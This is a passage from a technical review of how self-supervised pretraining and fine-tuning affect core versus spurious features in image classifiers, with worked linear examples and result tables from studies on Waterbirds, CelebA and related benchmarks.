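- 0.18 to the group with the same background and the other class
- 0.08 to the group with the same class and the other background
- 0.04 to the group that differs in both

Written as a matrix A, with the groups in the order waterbird on water, waterbird on land, landbird on water, landbird on land, the links are

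| | Waterbird, water | Waterbird, land | Landbird, water | Landbird, land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Waterbird, land | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Landbird, water | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Landbird, land | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

The analysis uses a version of the contrastive loss that amounts to minimizing ‖A − FFᵀ‖², where each row of F holds the features of one group. If F has k columns, the best solution uses the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The symmetry of A makes the eigenvectors easy to find:

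| Direction | Signs for the four groups | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | + + + + | 0.70 + 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 1.00 |
| Background | + − + − | 0.70 + 0.18 − 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.76 |
| Class | + + − − | 0.70 − 0.18 + 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.56 |
| Combination of both | + − − + | 0.70 − 0.18 − 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.48 |

The constant direction is the same for every image, so it carries no information. If there is room for only one more direction, the network keeps the background, because this leaves a loss of 0.56² + 0.48² = 0.54, compared with 0.76² + 0.48² = 0.81 for keeping the class direction. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on water then have identical features, so no head of any kind can tell them apart.

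The background eigenvalue exceeds the class eigenvalue by twice the difference between the 0.18 and 0.08 links. Which eigenvalue is larger therefore depends on whether augmentation more easily blurs the class or the background. It doesn't depend on a correlation between class and background, because all four groups are equally common.

If the network has room for a third direction, it also encodes the class, and a head fitted on balanced data can predict the class perfectly. A head fitted on biased data can still fail. The background feature is ±√0.76/2 = ±0.44, and the class feature is ±√0.56/2 = ±0.37. If the training data contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the head that separates them by the widest margin has weights proportional to these magnitudes. A waterbird on land then scores 0.37² − 0.44² = −0.05, so the head classifies it as a landbird.

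Hamidieh and colleagues conclude more generally that a widest-margin head converges to the spurious feature. Their lemma doesn't support this for balanced data, since it implies that both features are kept when there is room for them. In the corollary, the spurious classifier also has a smaller margin than the core one, which would favor the core feature. The symbols for the two kinds of link switch meaning between definitions, which matters when checking the proof.

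A ResNet-18 has 512 features rather than three, but real pictures also vary in far more than two ways. The network can still fail to encode the class if augmentation better preserves hundreds of other distinctions, such as kinds of shoreline or forest.

### SimSiam trained on biased data

To estimate the links in real datasets, the team trained linear classifiers on CLIP's features to tell two groups apart, then tested them on heavily augmented images. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for groups that share a background and 11.2% for groups that share a class. Groups that share the spurious feature also had the higher error on CelebA, a two-class ColorMNIST, and MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious feature is an indoor or outdoor setting.

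These errors don't come only from augmentation. A classifier may also confuse two groups because CLIP's features represent birds less well than backgrounds. Comparing the errors with those on unaugmented images would separate the two causes.

The main experiments trained SimSiam from random weights on the biased training sets, then fitted a linear head on group-balanced data. The backbone was a ResNet-50 for CelebA and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets. SimCLR and supervised training served as comparisons. The table gives WGA.

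| Dataset | SimSiam | SimCLR | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| ColorMNIST, two classes | 80.7% | 81.7% | 94.9% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 45.5% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with colored lines | 43.4% | 36.5% | 79.6% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 43.8% | 41.1% |

Supervised training gave better core features on four of the five datasets. The exception was Waterbirds, but SimSiam's result there isn't a success, because random guessing would score about 50%. SimSiam's features contain information about the background. A linear classifier trained on them had an error of 9.4% when separating two Waterbirds groups that differed only in background, but 44.9% when the groups differed only in the kind of bird.

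This is consistent with suppression, but the small dataset could also explain it. Supervised ResNet-50s trained from random weights on Waterbirds also scored only 53.9% with a balanced readout. MetaShift and CIFAR-10 are better evidence because supervised networks did learn the core feature on those datasets. However, the supervised network's score of 83.5% on MetaShift is surprisingly high for training from random weights, since a frozen ImageNet network scored 83.1% in the same study.

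The choice of augmentations may have made the problem worse. Hamidieh and colleagues followed the usual SimSiam recipe but left out random color changes, so the color of a digit or a line was identical in both views, much like the random codes of Chen and colleagues. Color changes would probably have helped on these two datasets, but on CelebA, where hair color is the core feature, they could have removed the information the task needs.

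### Rebalancing the pretraining data

If the spurious correlation caused the poor features, removing it before pretraining should help. Three ways of doing this were tested with SimSiam: matching the group proportions of the validation set, shrinking every group to the size of the smallest, and repeating minority images until all groups were equally large. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) with a balanced readout.

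| Dataset | Original data | Validation proportions | Smaller groups | Repeated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| ColorMNIST, two classes | 80.7% | 72.0% | 70.1% | 75.4% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10 with colored lines | 43.4% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 24.1% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 51.3% | 48.8% | 48.0% |

None of the three strategies helped consistently, and all of them lowered scores on ColorMNIST and CIFAR-10. A possible reason, based on the graph argument, is that equal groups don't change which feature best survives augmentation.

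Rebalancing also reduces the variety of the training images. Shrinking the Waterbirds groups to the size of the smallest leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, while equalizing them by repetition means showing each waterbird on land about 62 times. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of balance from the harm of having fewer distinct images. Results on CIFAR-10 also vary widely between runs, with a baseline standard deviation of 8.9 points, but the 19-point drop is too large for that to be a likely explanation.

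### Pruning the last layers

Hamidieh and colleagues propose *LateTVG*, which changes the network during pretraining rather than the data. One view goes through the ordinary encoder and the other through a copy in which the smallest weights of the last few layers are set to zero. Training makes the two outputs agree. The researchers reason that pruning mainly damages what a network has learned about unusual examples, so the loss on those examples rises and training gives them more weight. The method needs no group labels during pretraining.

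| Dataset | SimSiam | LateTVG, best setting | LateTVG, mean of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| ColorMNIST, two classes | 80.7% | 83.1% | 77.2% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 79.6% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with colored lines | 43.4% | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Users should expect worse results than the best pruning settings give. On MetaShift, the gain is 37 points with the best setting but averages 18 points over the top five, and on ColorMNIST the top-five average is below the baseline. On Waterbirds, the features remain nearly useless.

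Another test used 15 ImageNet classes in which networks rely heavily on context. Covering the object in gray reduced SimSiam's accuracy from 79.5% to 61.6%, so the network could classify most images from the rest of the picture. LateTVG lowered accuracy on the covered images, which the team interprets as less reliance on spurious features. But accuracy on the intact images also fell, leaving the gap at about 18 points, so the lower scores may just reflect a weaker network.

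### When the shortcut is perfect

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, reached a more favorable conclusion, also with networks trained on biased data. Each image in one of their datasets joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 always with a plane. They trained the same convolutional backbone in eight ways, then fitted one head on these data and another on data with random pairings. The table shows accuracy in recognizing the vehicle when the digit is uninformative.

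| Training of the backbone | Head fitted on biased data | Head fitted on random pairings |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL (mean) | 51.3% | 86.1% |
| Four autoencoders (mean) | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Supervised | 50.7% | 51.5% |

All the heads fitted on biased data relied on the digit, so comparing the methods with those heads would have shown no difference. The new heads show that the self-supervised networks had encoded the vehicle and the supervised network had not. Supervised training only has to tell 0 from 1 here, whereas self-supervised training has to tell apart thousands of images that all show a 0 and a car.

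Cropping may also have helped. The digit and the photograph occupy different halves of the image, so some crops probably contain little or no digit. Chen and colleagues repeated their digits across the whole of each ImageNet picture, which made them harder to crop out.

The results differ from those of Hamidieh and colleagues mainly because the shortcut was perfect. When some training images break the correlation, labels push a supervised network toward the core feature. Shi and colleagues varied the correlation between color and shape within a single dataset. When the correlation was perfect, the self-supervised networks averaged 82.7% when predicting shape, while the supervised one scored 44.0%. At correlations of 0 and 0.5, the two kinds of training did about equally well. The supervised networks trained on Dominoes images also lost the vehicle feature only when the correlation was 100%.

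Results also varied within each family of methods. On the colored shapes, BYOL reached 91.1% and SimSiam only 69.2%, so Hamidieh and colleagues' relatively weak results may partly reflect their choice of SimSiam. The autoencoders averaged 52.5%, which suggests that learning to reconstruct an image doesn't guarantee that a linear head can identify its shape.

The advantage was smaller on real images. On tissue scans from several hospitals, where hospital and diagnosis were artificially made to correlate perfectly, the self-supervised networks averaged 80.9%, the autoencoders 83.1% and the supervised network 73.4%. The supervised score varied by about six points between runs. On satellite photographs without an added correlation, supervised training did better, with a WGA of 35.6% against 29.6%.

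### Pretraining on ImageNet instead

Self-supervised pretraining produces much better features when it uses a large, general image collection. In an appendix, Hamidieh and colleagues applied linear probes to frozen ResNet-50s that had been pretrained in different ways. The supervised, SimCLR and SimSiam models were pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA).

| Dataset | Supervised | SimCLR | SimSiam | CLIP |
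|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.4% | 87.2% | 84.4% | 87.2% |
| Waterbirds | 84.3% | 78.8% | 79.3% | 81.1% |
| MetaShift | 83.1% | 79.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
| ColorMNIST, two classes | 85.4% | 85.5% | 86.4% | 88.9% |

SimSiam reaches 79.3% on Waterbirds, 31 points more than when trained only on Waterbirds. The backbone is also larger, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The comparison with supervised pretraining fits the earlier account of what ImageNet labels contribute. Supervised weights perform better on Waterbirds, but SimCLR is 8 points ahead on CelebA, probably because hair color can help it distinguish between photographs of people.

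Izmailov and colleagues ran a similar comparison with full fine-tuning. They started each ResNet-50 from random weights or from supervised, DINO, SimCLR or Barlow Twins pretraining on ImageNet-1k, trained it on the task, and then applied a balanced readout. Supervised pretraining was best overall, and the three self-supervised methods came close. Random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and satellite images but were only slightly behind on CelebA.

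These results are consistent with the suppression experiments because the pretraining images differed. SimSiam learns poor bird features when trained on 4,795 Waterbirds images but usable ones when trained on 1.3 million varied photographs. Fine-tuning with labels can then improve the usable features. No self-supervised method in the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues relied on Waterbirds alone to learn bird features.

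Rebalancing Waterbirds to remove its spurious correlation barely changed the score, so the correlation is probably not the main reason for the contrast. ImageNet has far more images, and more of them show a large object near the center, which cropping is less likely to remove. One could test whether these differences explain the contrast by pretraining SimSiam on random ImageNet subsets, starting with 4,795 images, and on Waterbirds-style collages of ImageNet objects with uncorrelated backgrounds. If the number of images explains it, the readout should improve steadily as the subset grows. If object size matters more, the collages should do worse than ordinary photographs at every dataset size.

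### Newer self-supervised backbones

DINOv2 was trained on a much larger dataset than ImageNet-1k. Its high score on Waterbirds and MoCo-v3's low one came from heads fitted on biased data, so these scores don't measure the content of the features alone. *A²* (2026) uses a more suitable test, applying DFR to frozen DINOv2 features without fine-tuning. It does this to compare group balancing against cropping images around the regions the network attends to, on the same backbone.

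The test is easiest to interpret on Waterbirds, which has a validation set with all four groups. Spawrious and MetaShift have no such set here, so the heads are fitted on balanced samples of the training data. If some combinations of class and background are missing from those data, balancing can't remove the correlation, and a low score could be due to the head rather than DINOv2's features.

The fitting method also affects results for these backbones. Holstege and colleagues trained linear probes on features from a DINO vision transformer. Whitening the features helped on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it did about as well as standardizing them. A comparison of DINOv2 with its successor DINOv3, or with supervised networks, would therefore need the same preprocessing and balanced data for every backbone.

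### Generated backgrounds as positive pairs

The suppression experiments suggest fixing this by making the background differ between the two views. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, did this with generated images. They located each bird with a detection network, separated it from its background with a segmentation network, and used an image generator to produce four backgrounds, two with water and two with land. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for 10 epochs with a contrastive loss, using pictures of the same bird on different backgrounds as matching views.

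In the graph example, this would make a picture as likely to match the group with the same class but the other background as to match its own group. Averaging the links over backgrounds turns 0.70 and 0.08 into 0.39 each, and 0.18 and 0.04 into 0.11 each. The class eigenvalue stays at 0.39 + 0.39 − 0.11 − 0.11 = 0.56, while the background eigenvalue falls from 0.76 to zero, so training now favors keeping the class direction.

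After this stage, the team fine-tuned the network with group labels, mostly using group DRO. WGA on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% when they skipped the contrastive stage and used the generated pictures only as extra training data.

Other parts of the recipe mattered more. Removing the lower learning rates for early layers reduced WGA to 85.8%, and removing a short warm-up before group DRO reduced it to 87.7%. DFR reached 92.3% in the same comparison without generated images, and the full method's 0.2-point lead over it is within the variation between runs.

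The 92.5% also reflects a head trained with group labels. Comparing balanced readouts from before and after the contrastive stage would show whether the bird features themselves improved. ImageNet pretraining already supplies good bird features, so a stronger test would start from random weights, where SimSiam with ordinary views reached a WGA of only 48.3%.

The method requires the user to know which part of the picture is the core feature and be able to cut it out. This is possible for a bird in front of a lake but harder for CelebA, where the spurious feature is gender and changing it would mean altering the face while keeping the hair the same.

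## How full fine-tuning changes pretrained core features

Most users fine-tune all of a pretrained network's weights on their own data, which contains the spurious correlation. This usually improves the balanced readout, by a few points on Waterbirds and by more on CelebA, but it can also damage useful features the network already had.

### Feature distortion in a linear network

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how this damage can arise in a network with two linear layers. The backbone is a matrix B that turns an input x into features Bx, and the head is a vector v, so the output is v·Bx. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds their targets, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

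2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

This gradient ends with the factor X, so each of its rows is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction u is perpendicular to all of these inputs, then Xu = 0 and fine-tuning leaves Bu at its pretrained value. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features in some directions but not in others, which the paper calls *feature distortion*. The head adapts to the changed features, but its new weights also apply to the unchanged ones, for which they may be wrong.

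Suppose a backbone has a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with pretrained weights b = (1, 1), and the head is a single number, v = 0.2. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, so the feature is already perfect and the head only has to grow to 1. The only training point is (1, 0), with target 1. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change as follows:

dv/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)b₁, db₁/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)v, db₂/dt = 0.

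Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b₁ gives the same right-hand side, so v² − b₁² stays at its initial value, 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + 0.96v² − 1 = 0, so v = 0.793 and b₁ = 1.261. The unseen point (0, 1) also has target 1, but its output is vb₂ = 0.793.

| Procedure | Feature of (1, 0) | Feature of (0, 1) | Head | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
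|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.261 | 1 | 0.793 | 1 | 0.793 |
| Head only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning, then a new balanced head | 1.261 | 1 | 0.873 | 1.10 | 0.87 |

Fitting the head first gives the correct output for both points. The training error is then zero, so the gradient is also zero and further fine-tuning does not change the feature.

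The last row corresponds to a balanced readout. A least-squares head fitted to both points has the weight (1.261 + 1)/(1.261² + 1) = 0.873, which is too large for one point and too small for the other, and no single weight can fit both exactly. A real backbone has thousands of features, and if another feature responded to x₁ alone, the head could use it to subtract the excess. Distortion also matters less in classification, where only the sign of the output counts, and both signs are correct here.

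### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error of a fine-tuned linear network when the test inputs include directions absent from the training data. If L is the squared error on those inputs, then throughout training

√L ≥ √σ · [(cos θ/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖)/(1 + ‖w‖)² − ε].

Here k is the number of features, w is the vector of correct overall weights, ε is the error in the pretrained features, and θ is the angle between the directions the features respond to and the directions missing in training. The number σ is positive if the test inputs vary in every direction. The starting head v₀ enters through φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|, where v\* is the correct head.

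If the pretrained features are good and the head starts out wrong, fine-tuning will get some unfamiliar inputs wrong, and stopping early won't help. In the example, the output for (0, 1) climbs from 0.2 to 0.793 and is closest to 1 at the end. If the pretrained features are poor, ε is large and the limit can fall below zero, in which case it rules nothing out.

The proof uses the same link between head and backbone as the example. The model can do well in the unseen directions, where the features don't change, only if the head gets close to v\*. But moving the head that far also changes the features in the training directions, which causes errors there.

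With perfect features, a linear probe has no error on unfamiliar inputs, and neither does a network that starts from the probe's head and is then fully fine-tuned. The proof for the fine-tuned network covers only perfect features, where the probe alone would be enough. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better than the probe on inputs like the training data, because it can adjust the features to fit that data.

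### Results on ten shifted test sets

Kumar and colleagues then compared the three procedures on real images, using ResNet-50s with several kinds of pretraining and a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on shifted test data, except in the last row. "Probe first" means fitting the head on frozen features and then fine-tuning the whole model.

| Training and test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe first |
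|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL photographs | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30, new subclasses | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17, new subclasses | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images, new continents | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average of these and four ImageNet variants | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
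| Average on ordinary test data | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

The probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which were designed to resemble the original data, so the theory predicts little benefit from freezing. Probing first and then fine-tuning gave the best average on both the original and the shifted test data. The paper reports it as best on all ten shifted sets, but on Entity-30 the probe alone scored 0.9 points higher, a difference within the uncertainty.

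The probe's seven-point average advantage comes mostly from DomainNet and two ImageNet variants, one with artistic renditions and one with unusually difficult photographs. On the other seven test sets, the advantage averages about one point. Large losses from full fine-tuning therefore seem to require an unusually large shift or a small training set. DomainNet has only about 20,000 training images, and full fine-tuning was also worse there on ordinary test data.

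Three further checks support parts of the theory. Full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and the probe 67.1%, even when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen using the shifted test data. With an older, weaker self-supervised network on Living-17, full fine-tuning scored 71% on shifted data and the probe 66%, as expected when the pretrained features are poor. Training the probe before fine-tuning changed the Living-17 features about one-twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

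A fourth check fits the theory less well. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar images' features moved farther, as the theory predicts, but only by about 13%. In the linear model, features in unseen directions don't move at all. Layers in a deep network share weights across all images, so a change made for one image affects many others.

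In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) found that full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 beat the probe on both shifted test sets, including STL, where Kumar's team had found the reverse. Both teams used a ResNet-50, so the result on STL probably depends on the training settings.

All of these heads learned from the original training data, so the scores don't measure how much information about the core feature was left in the backbone.

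### From unfamiliar inputs to minority groups

The theory concerns directions missing from the training data. A spurious correlation creates such a direction only if it is perfect. Let x₁ be the bird and x₂ the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose the pretrained feature responds only to the bird, so b = (1, 0), and again v = 0.2. If the training set has only waterbirds on water, (1, 1), and landbirds on land, (−1, −1), every update to b is a multiple of (1, 1). So when fine-tuning increases the feature's weight on the bird, it also increases the weight on the background by the same amount.

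The same calculation as before ends at b = (1.198, 0.198) and v = 0.717. A waterbird on water gets the correct output of 1, but a waterbird on land gets 0.717. The land output still has the right sign, but it is closer to the decision boundary, so noise would cause more errors. A probe on the frozen feature would output 1 in both cases.

If the training data include a few waterbirds on land, they cover both directions, and training to zero error leads to vb = (1, 0), which removes the background from the feature again. The Waterbirds dataset has 240 such counterexamples, so the linear theory gives little reason to expect lasting damage from fine-tuning on it.

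The Waterbirds results are consistent with this. Full fine-tuning on the biased data gave Ghosal and Li's ViT-B/16 a much higher worst-group accuracy than a linear probe did. Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 could still recognize birds on a plain gray background, even when it was fine-tuned without any counterexamples.

Trivedi and colleagues tested fine-tuning under a spurious correlation more directly. They joined CIFAR-10 photographs to MNIST digits, using all ten classes of each, and the photograph determined the label. They used a ResNet-50 with self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy when the digits are random and the photographs come from STL.

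| Training | 95% correlation | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Probe first, then full fine-tuning | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Random weights | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |

Full fine-tuning did much worse than the probe at every correlation level. At 100% correlation, the fine-tuned network scored 97.9% when the digit matched the photograph and 27.0% when it didn't, which shows that it had learned to use the digit. The probe scored 95.1% and 77.0%. Freezing the backbone protects well against reliance on the digit, probably because ImageNet pretraining makes objects prominent in the features and recognizing handwritten digits is of little help in that task. Freezing helps less on Waterbirds because the pretrained features already represent scenery well.

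Trivedi et al. attribute the failure to simplicity bias, saying the fine-tuned network does not use its expressive pretrained features. These scores alone can't show whether the network still has those features. The Dominoes networks in Kirichenko et al. also relied on the digit at 95% and 99% spurious correlation, yet a readout trained on balanced data recovered the core feature. Training the same kind of readout on Trivedi et al.'s fine-tuned network would show how much of the drop from 77% to 27% comes from damaged features.

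### Longer training mostly harms the head

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tracked original-head WGA during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 networks, pretrained on ImageNet-1k, until the training loss was nearly zero, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA.

They compared three ways of balancing the two classes without group labels. *Subsetting* discards images from the larger class, *upsampling* draws images from the smaller class more often, and *upweighting* multiplies the loss on those images. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy (WGA) collapsed during training with upsampling and upweighting, until it was no better than without balancing. Both methods make each blond image count 5.7 times as much as each non-blond one, and the team believes that the network overfits the 1,387 blond men.

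Subsetting worked best on CelebA, with a WGA of 74.1%, because it keeps every blond man. On Waterbirds it lowered WGA, since cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. The best method on Waterbirds was a mixture that discards images to reduce the imbalance to 2:1 and then upsamples. It reached 81.1%, versus 79.9% for upsampling alone.

Izmailov and colleagues found similar declines with a ResNet-50 and also measured the readout. The table compares the checkpoint with the best validation WGA to the final checkpoint. Class-balanced sampling is the same as LaBonte's upsampling, and group-balanced sampling balances the four groups instead of the classes.

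| Dataset | Training method | Original head: best → final | Balanced readout: best → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Class-balanced sampling | 76.8% → 46.1% | 89.6% → 88.3% |
| CelebA | Group-balanced sampling | 83.7% → 49.1% | 89.8% → 85.4% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 90.6% → 66.3% | 91.1% → 90.4% |
| Waterbirds | Class-balanced sampling | 74.5% → 65.4% | 89.1% → 90.4% |
| Waterbirds | Group-balanced sampling | 77.4% → 67.7% | 90.7% → 91.3% |
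| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.7% → 68.5% | 89.9% → 88.2% |

The original head lost 9 to 35 points, while the readout lost at most 4.4. The collapse that LaBonte et al. observed on CelebA is therefore probably also a failure of the head, although they didn't fit a new head to check. The readout's largest drop came from group-balanced sampling on CelebA. This method samples each blond man about 52 times as often as each non-blond woman, which may push the backbone toward memorizing individual photographs.

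With standard training, the readout was close to its best within five epochs, although the Waterbirds runs lasted 100, and it then stayed roughly flat even when the original head got worse. Early stopping can therefore help someone who has to keep the original head, but it makes little difference to someone who will replace it.

Izmailov and colleagues also found that some training settings have opposite effects on the head and the features. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had the lowest original-head WGA, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest readout WGA. On Waterbirds, covering random blocks of the training images lowered readout WGA. The team suggests that a block is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background, so this setting probably does harm the core features.

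The readout may be stable partly because fine-tuning rarely goes far enough to erase the differences within a class. In *neural collapse*, all training images of a class end up with nearly identical features, so a readout could learn little from them beyond their labels. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, tracked the ratio of within-class to between-class variation for a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that collapse occurred only after prolonged training, if at all.

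The features of minority images may still be less consistent than those of other images. LaBonte and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of each group's features after class-balanced fine-tuning. Within each class, the minority group's largest eigenvalue was at least as large as the majority group's in every run but one, so minority features varied at least as much along their main direction. The class with the larger ratio of minority to majority eigenvalues usually also had the larger accuracy gap between its groups.

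This pattern doesn't show that fine-tuning causes the spread, because the paper doesn't report the same measurement for the pretrained weights. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the largest eigenvalue. The paper defines the matrices using training images, so the one for waterbirds on land uses only 56 images. Repeating the calculation before and after fine-tuning, with the same number of held-out images from each group, would address both problems.

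### Reading from earlier layers

Training might also push information about the core feature out of the last layer while earlier layers still hold it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, looked for such features in fine-tuned ResNet-50s:

1. Join the features from all layers into one long list.
2. Fit a linear head to this list on group-balanced data, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature toward zero together.
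3. Rank the features by the size of their weights and keep a small top fraction.
4. Fit a new head on the selected features with balanced validation data.

The table compares this with ordinary DFR and a third method that leaves the features in place but retrains the scales and shifts in the network's normalization layers. HAM10000 is a collection of skin lesion images.

| Dataset | DFR, last layer | Readout from all layers | Retrained scales and shifts |
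|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% | 85.5% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| HAM10000 | 67.3% | 69.7% | 53.6% |

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) rose by 2.6 points on CelebA and fell by 1.9 on Waterbirds. The gain on HAM10000 is about as large as the variation between runs. The CelebA gain is also less impressive than it looks, because Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% from the last layer alone. Most of the selected features came from late layers, so the early layers of fine-tuned networks don't seem to contain much core information that a linear head can use.

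Hameed and colleagues selected more features from early layers when they used unbalanced data, which they attribute to strong spurious features in those layers. Running the same selection procedure on the pretrained weights would show whether fine-tuning moved any core features between layers.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried adapting the backbone, instead of only training a readout on its features. They retrained progressively more of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the small group-balanced validation set.

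| Part retrained | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last residual block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers, from scratch | 35.6% | 77.8% |

Retraining more than the last layer didn't help on either dataset, and retraining the last block lowered worst-group accuracy by 2 to 5 points, probably because there were too few images.

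Full fine-tuning from the pretrained weights gave 89.3% on Waterbirds, so training more layers accounts for only about 4 points of the 57-point gap between the first and last rows. The last row doesn't show how full fine-tuning changes a pretrained network, because "from scratch" discards the pretrained weights.

### Fitting the head before fine-tuning

Probing first is the remedy with the clearest theoretical support. A head that already works produces small errors, so the backbone receives small updates. Trivedi and colleagues measured the similarity between features before and after adaptation using *centered kernel alignment*, a score that equals 1 when the features haven't changed. The similarity was 0.61 on DomainNet and 0.78 on Living-17 after full fine-tuning, compared with 0.92 and 0.99 when probing came first.

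On these two datasets, probing first worked acceptably only with very small learning rates and frozen normalization layers. Kumar and colleagues report that probing first beat both a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights and a higher learning rate for the head on Living-17.

Neither paper reports WGA on Waterbirds or CelebA, and the benefit may not carry over to them. The theory assumes a probe close to the correct head, but a probe trained on biased data may give the background too much weight. Fine-tuning from such a probe would preserve the bird features but would also start with too much weight on the background. Trivedi and colleagues warn that if the probe already fits the training data through the simple feature, the backbone may receive no gradient toward the complex one.

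Three methods were tested for making the probe rely on more than one feature before fine-tuning. Two add small, deliberately chosen disturbances to the features during probing. The third trains several sparse heads together and averages their weights. On the digit-and-photograph images with random digits, all three raised accuracy by at least 2 percentage points compared with ordinary probing followed by fine-tuning. The benefits were inconsistent on real datasets: the averaged heads raised mean accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 data from 86.8% to 88.9%, but lowered accuracy on Living-17 from 82.6% to 81.6%.

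With a few hundred group-labeled images, a user could instead start fine-tuning from a balanced head. An experiment on Waterbirds and CelebA could test whether the starting head matters for minority groups by fine-tuning from a random head, a biased probe and a balanced probe. It would need to measure WGA with both the network's original head and a balanced readout, because a better starting head could improve the final head without preserving more of the pretrained features.

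### Partial fine-tuning and weight averaging

Another way to limit distortion is to fine-tune only some layers, or to fine-tune layers at different speeds. Kirichenko and colleagues mention follow-up work showing that the best layers to retrain depend on the kind of shift. The worst-group numbers above for the last block and the normalization layers don't test partial fine-tuning as a replacement for full fine-tuning, because in both cases the network had already been fully fine-tuned on the biased data and was then partly retrained to try to repair it.

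Yadav and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. Their method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by almost 7 points without lower learning rates for early layers. This suggests that limiting changes to early layers can help, but their method also used generated backgrounds and group labels, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary fine-tuning.

*Weight averaging* allows full fine-tuning and then moves the network part of the way back. If θ₀ holds the pretrained weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the final weights are

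(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

with α between 0 and 1. Kumar and colleagues cite concurrent work in which averaging a zero-shot network with its fine-tuned version reduced the trade-off between ordinary and shifted accuracy. They don't give results for minority groups. The method suits CLIP because its text-derived head works before fine-tuning. With a randomly initialized head, averaging would mix useless weights back in, so the head would need separate treatment.

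On Waterbirds, CLIP's zero-shot head already relies on the background, so interpolating back toward the zero-shot model may restore both good features and a bad weighting of them. A balanced readout at several values of α would separate the two effects.

### Larger backbones

Kumar and colleagues expect distortion to matter more as pretrained features improve, because fine-tuning can do more damage to better features. The Waterbirds experiments don't show this, since fine-tuning left the balanced readout of the ConvNeXt Large almost unchanged. This result doesn't contradict the theory's prediction for directions missing from the training data, because Waterbirds contains counterexamples to the spurious correlation.

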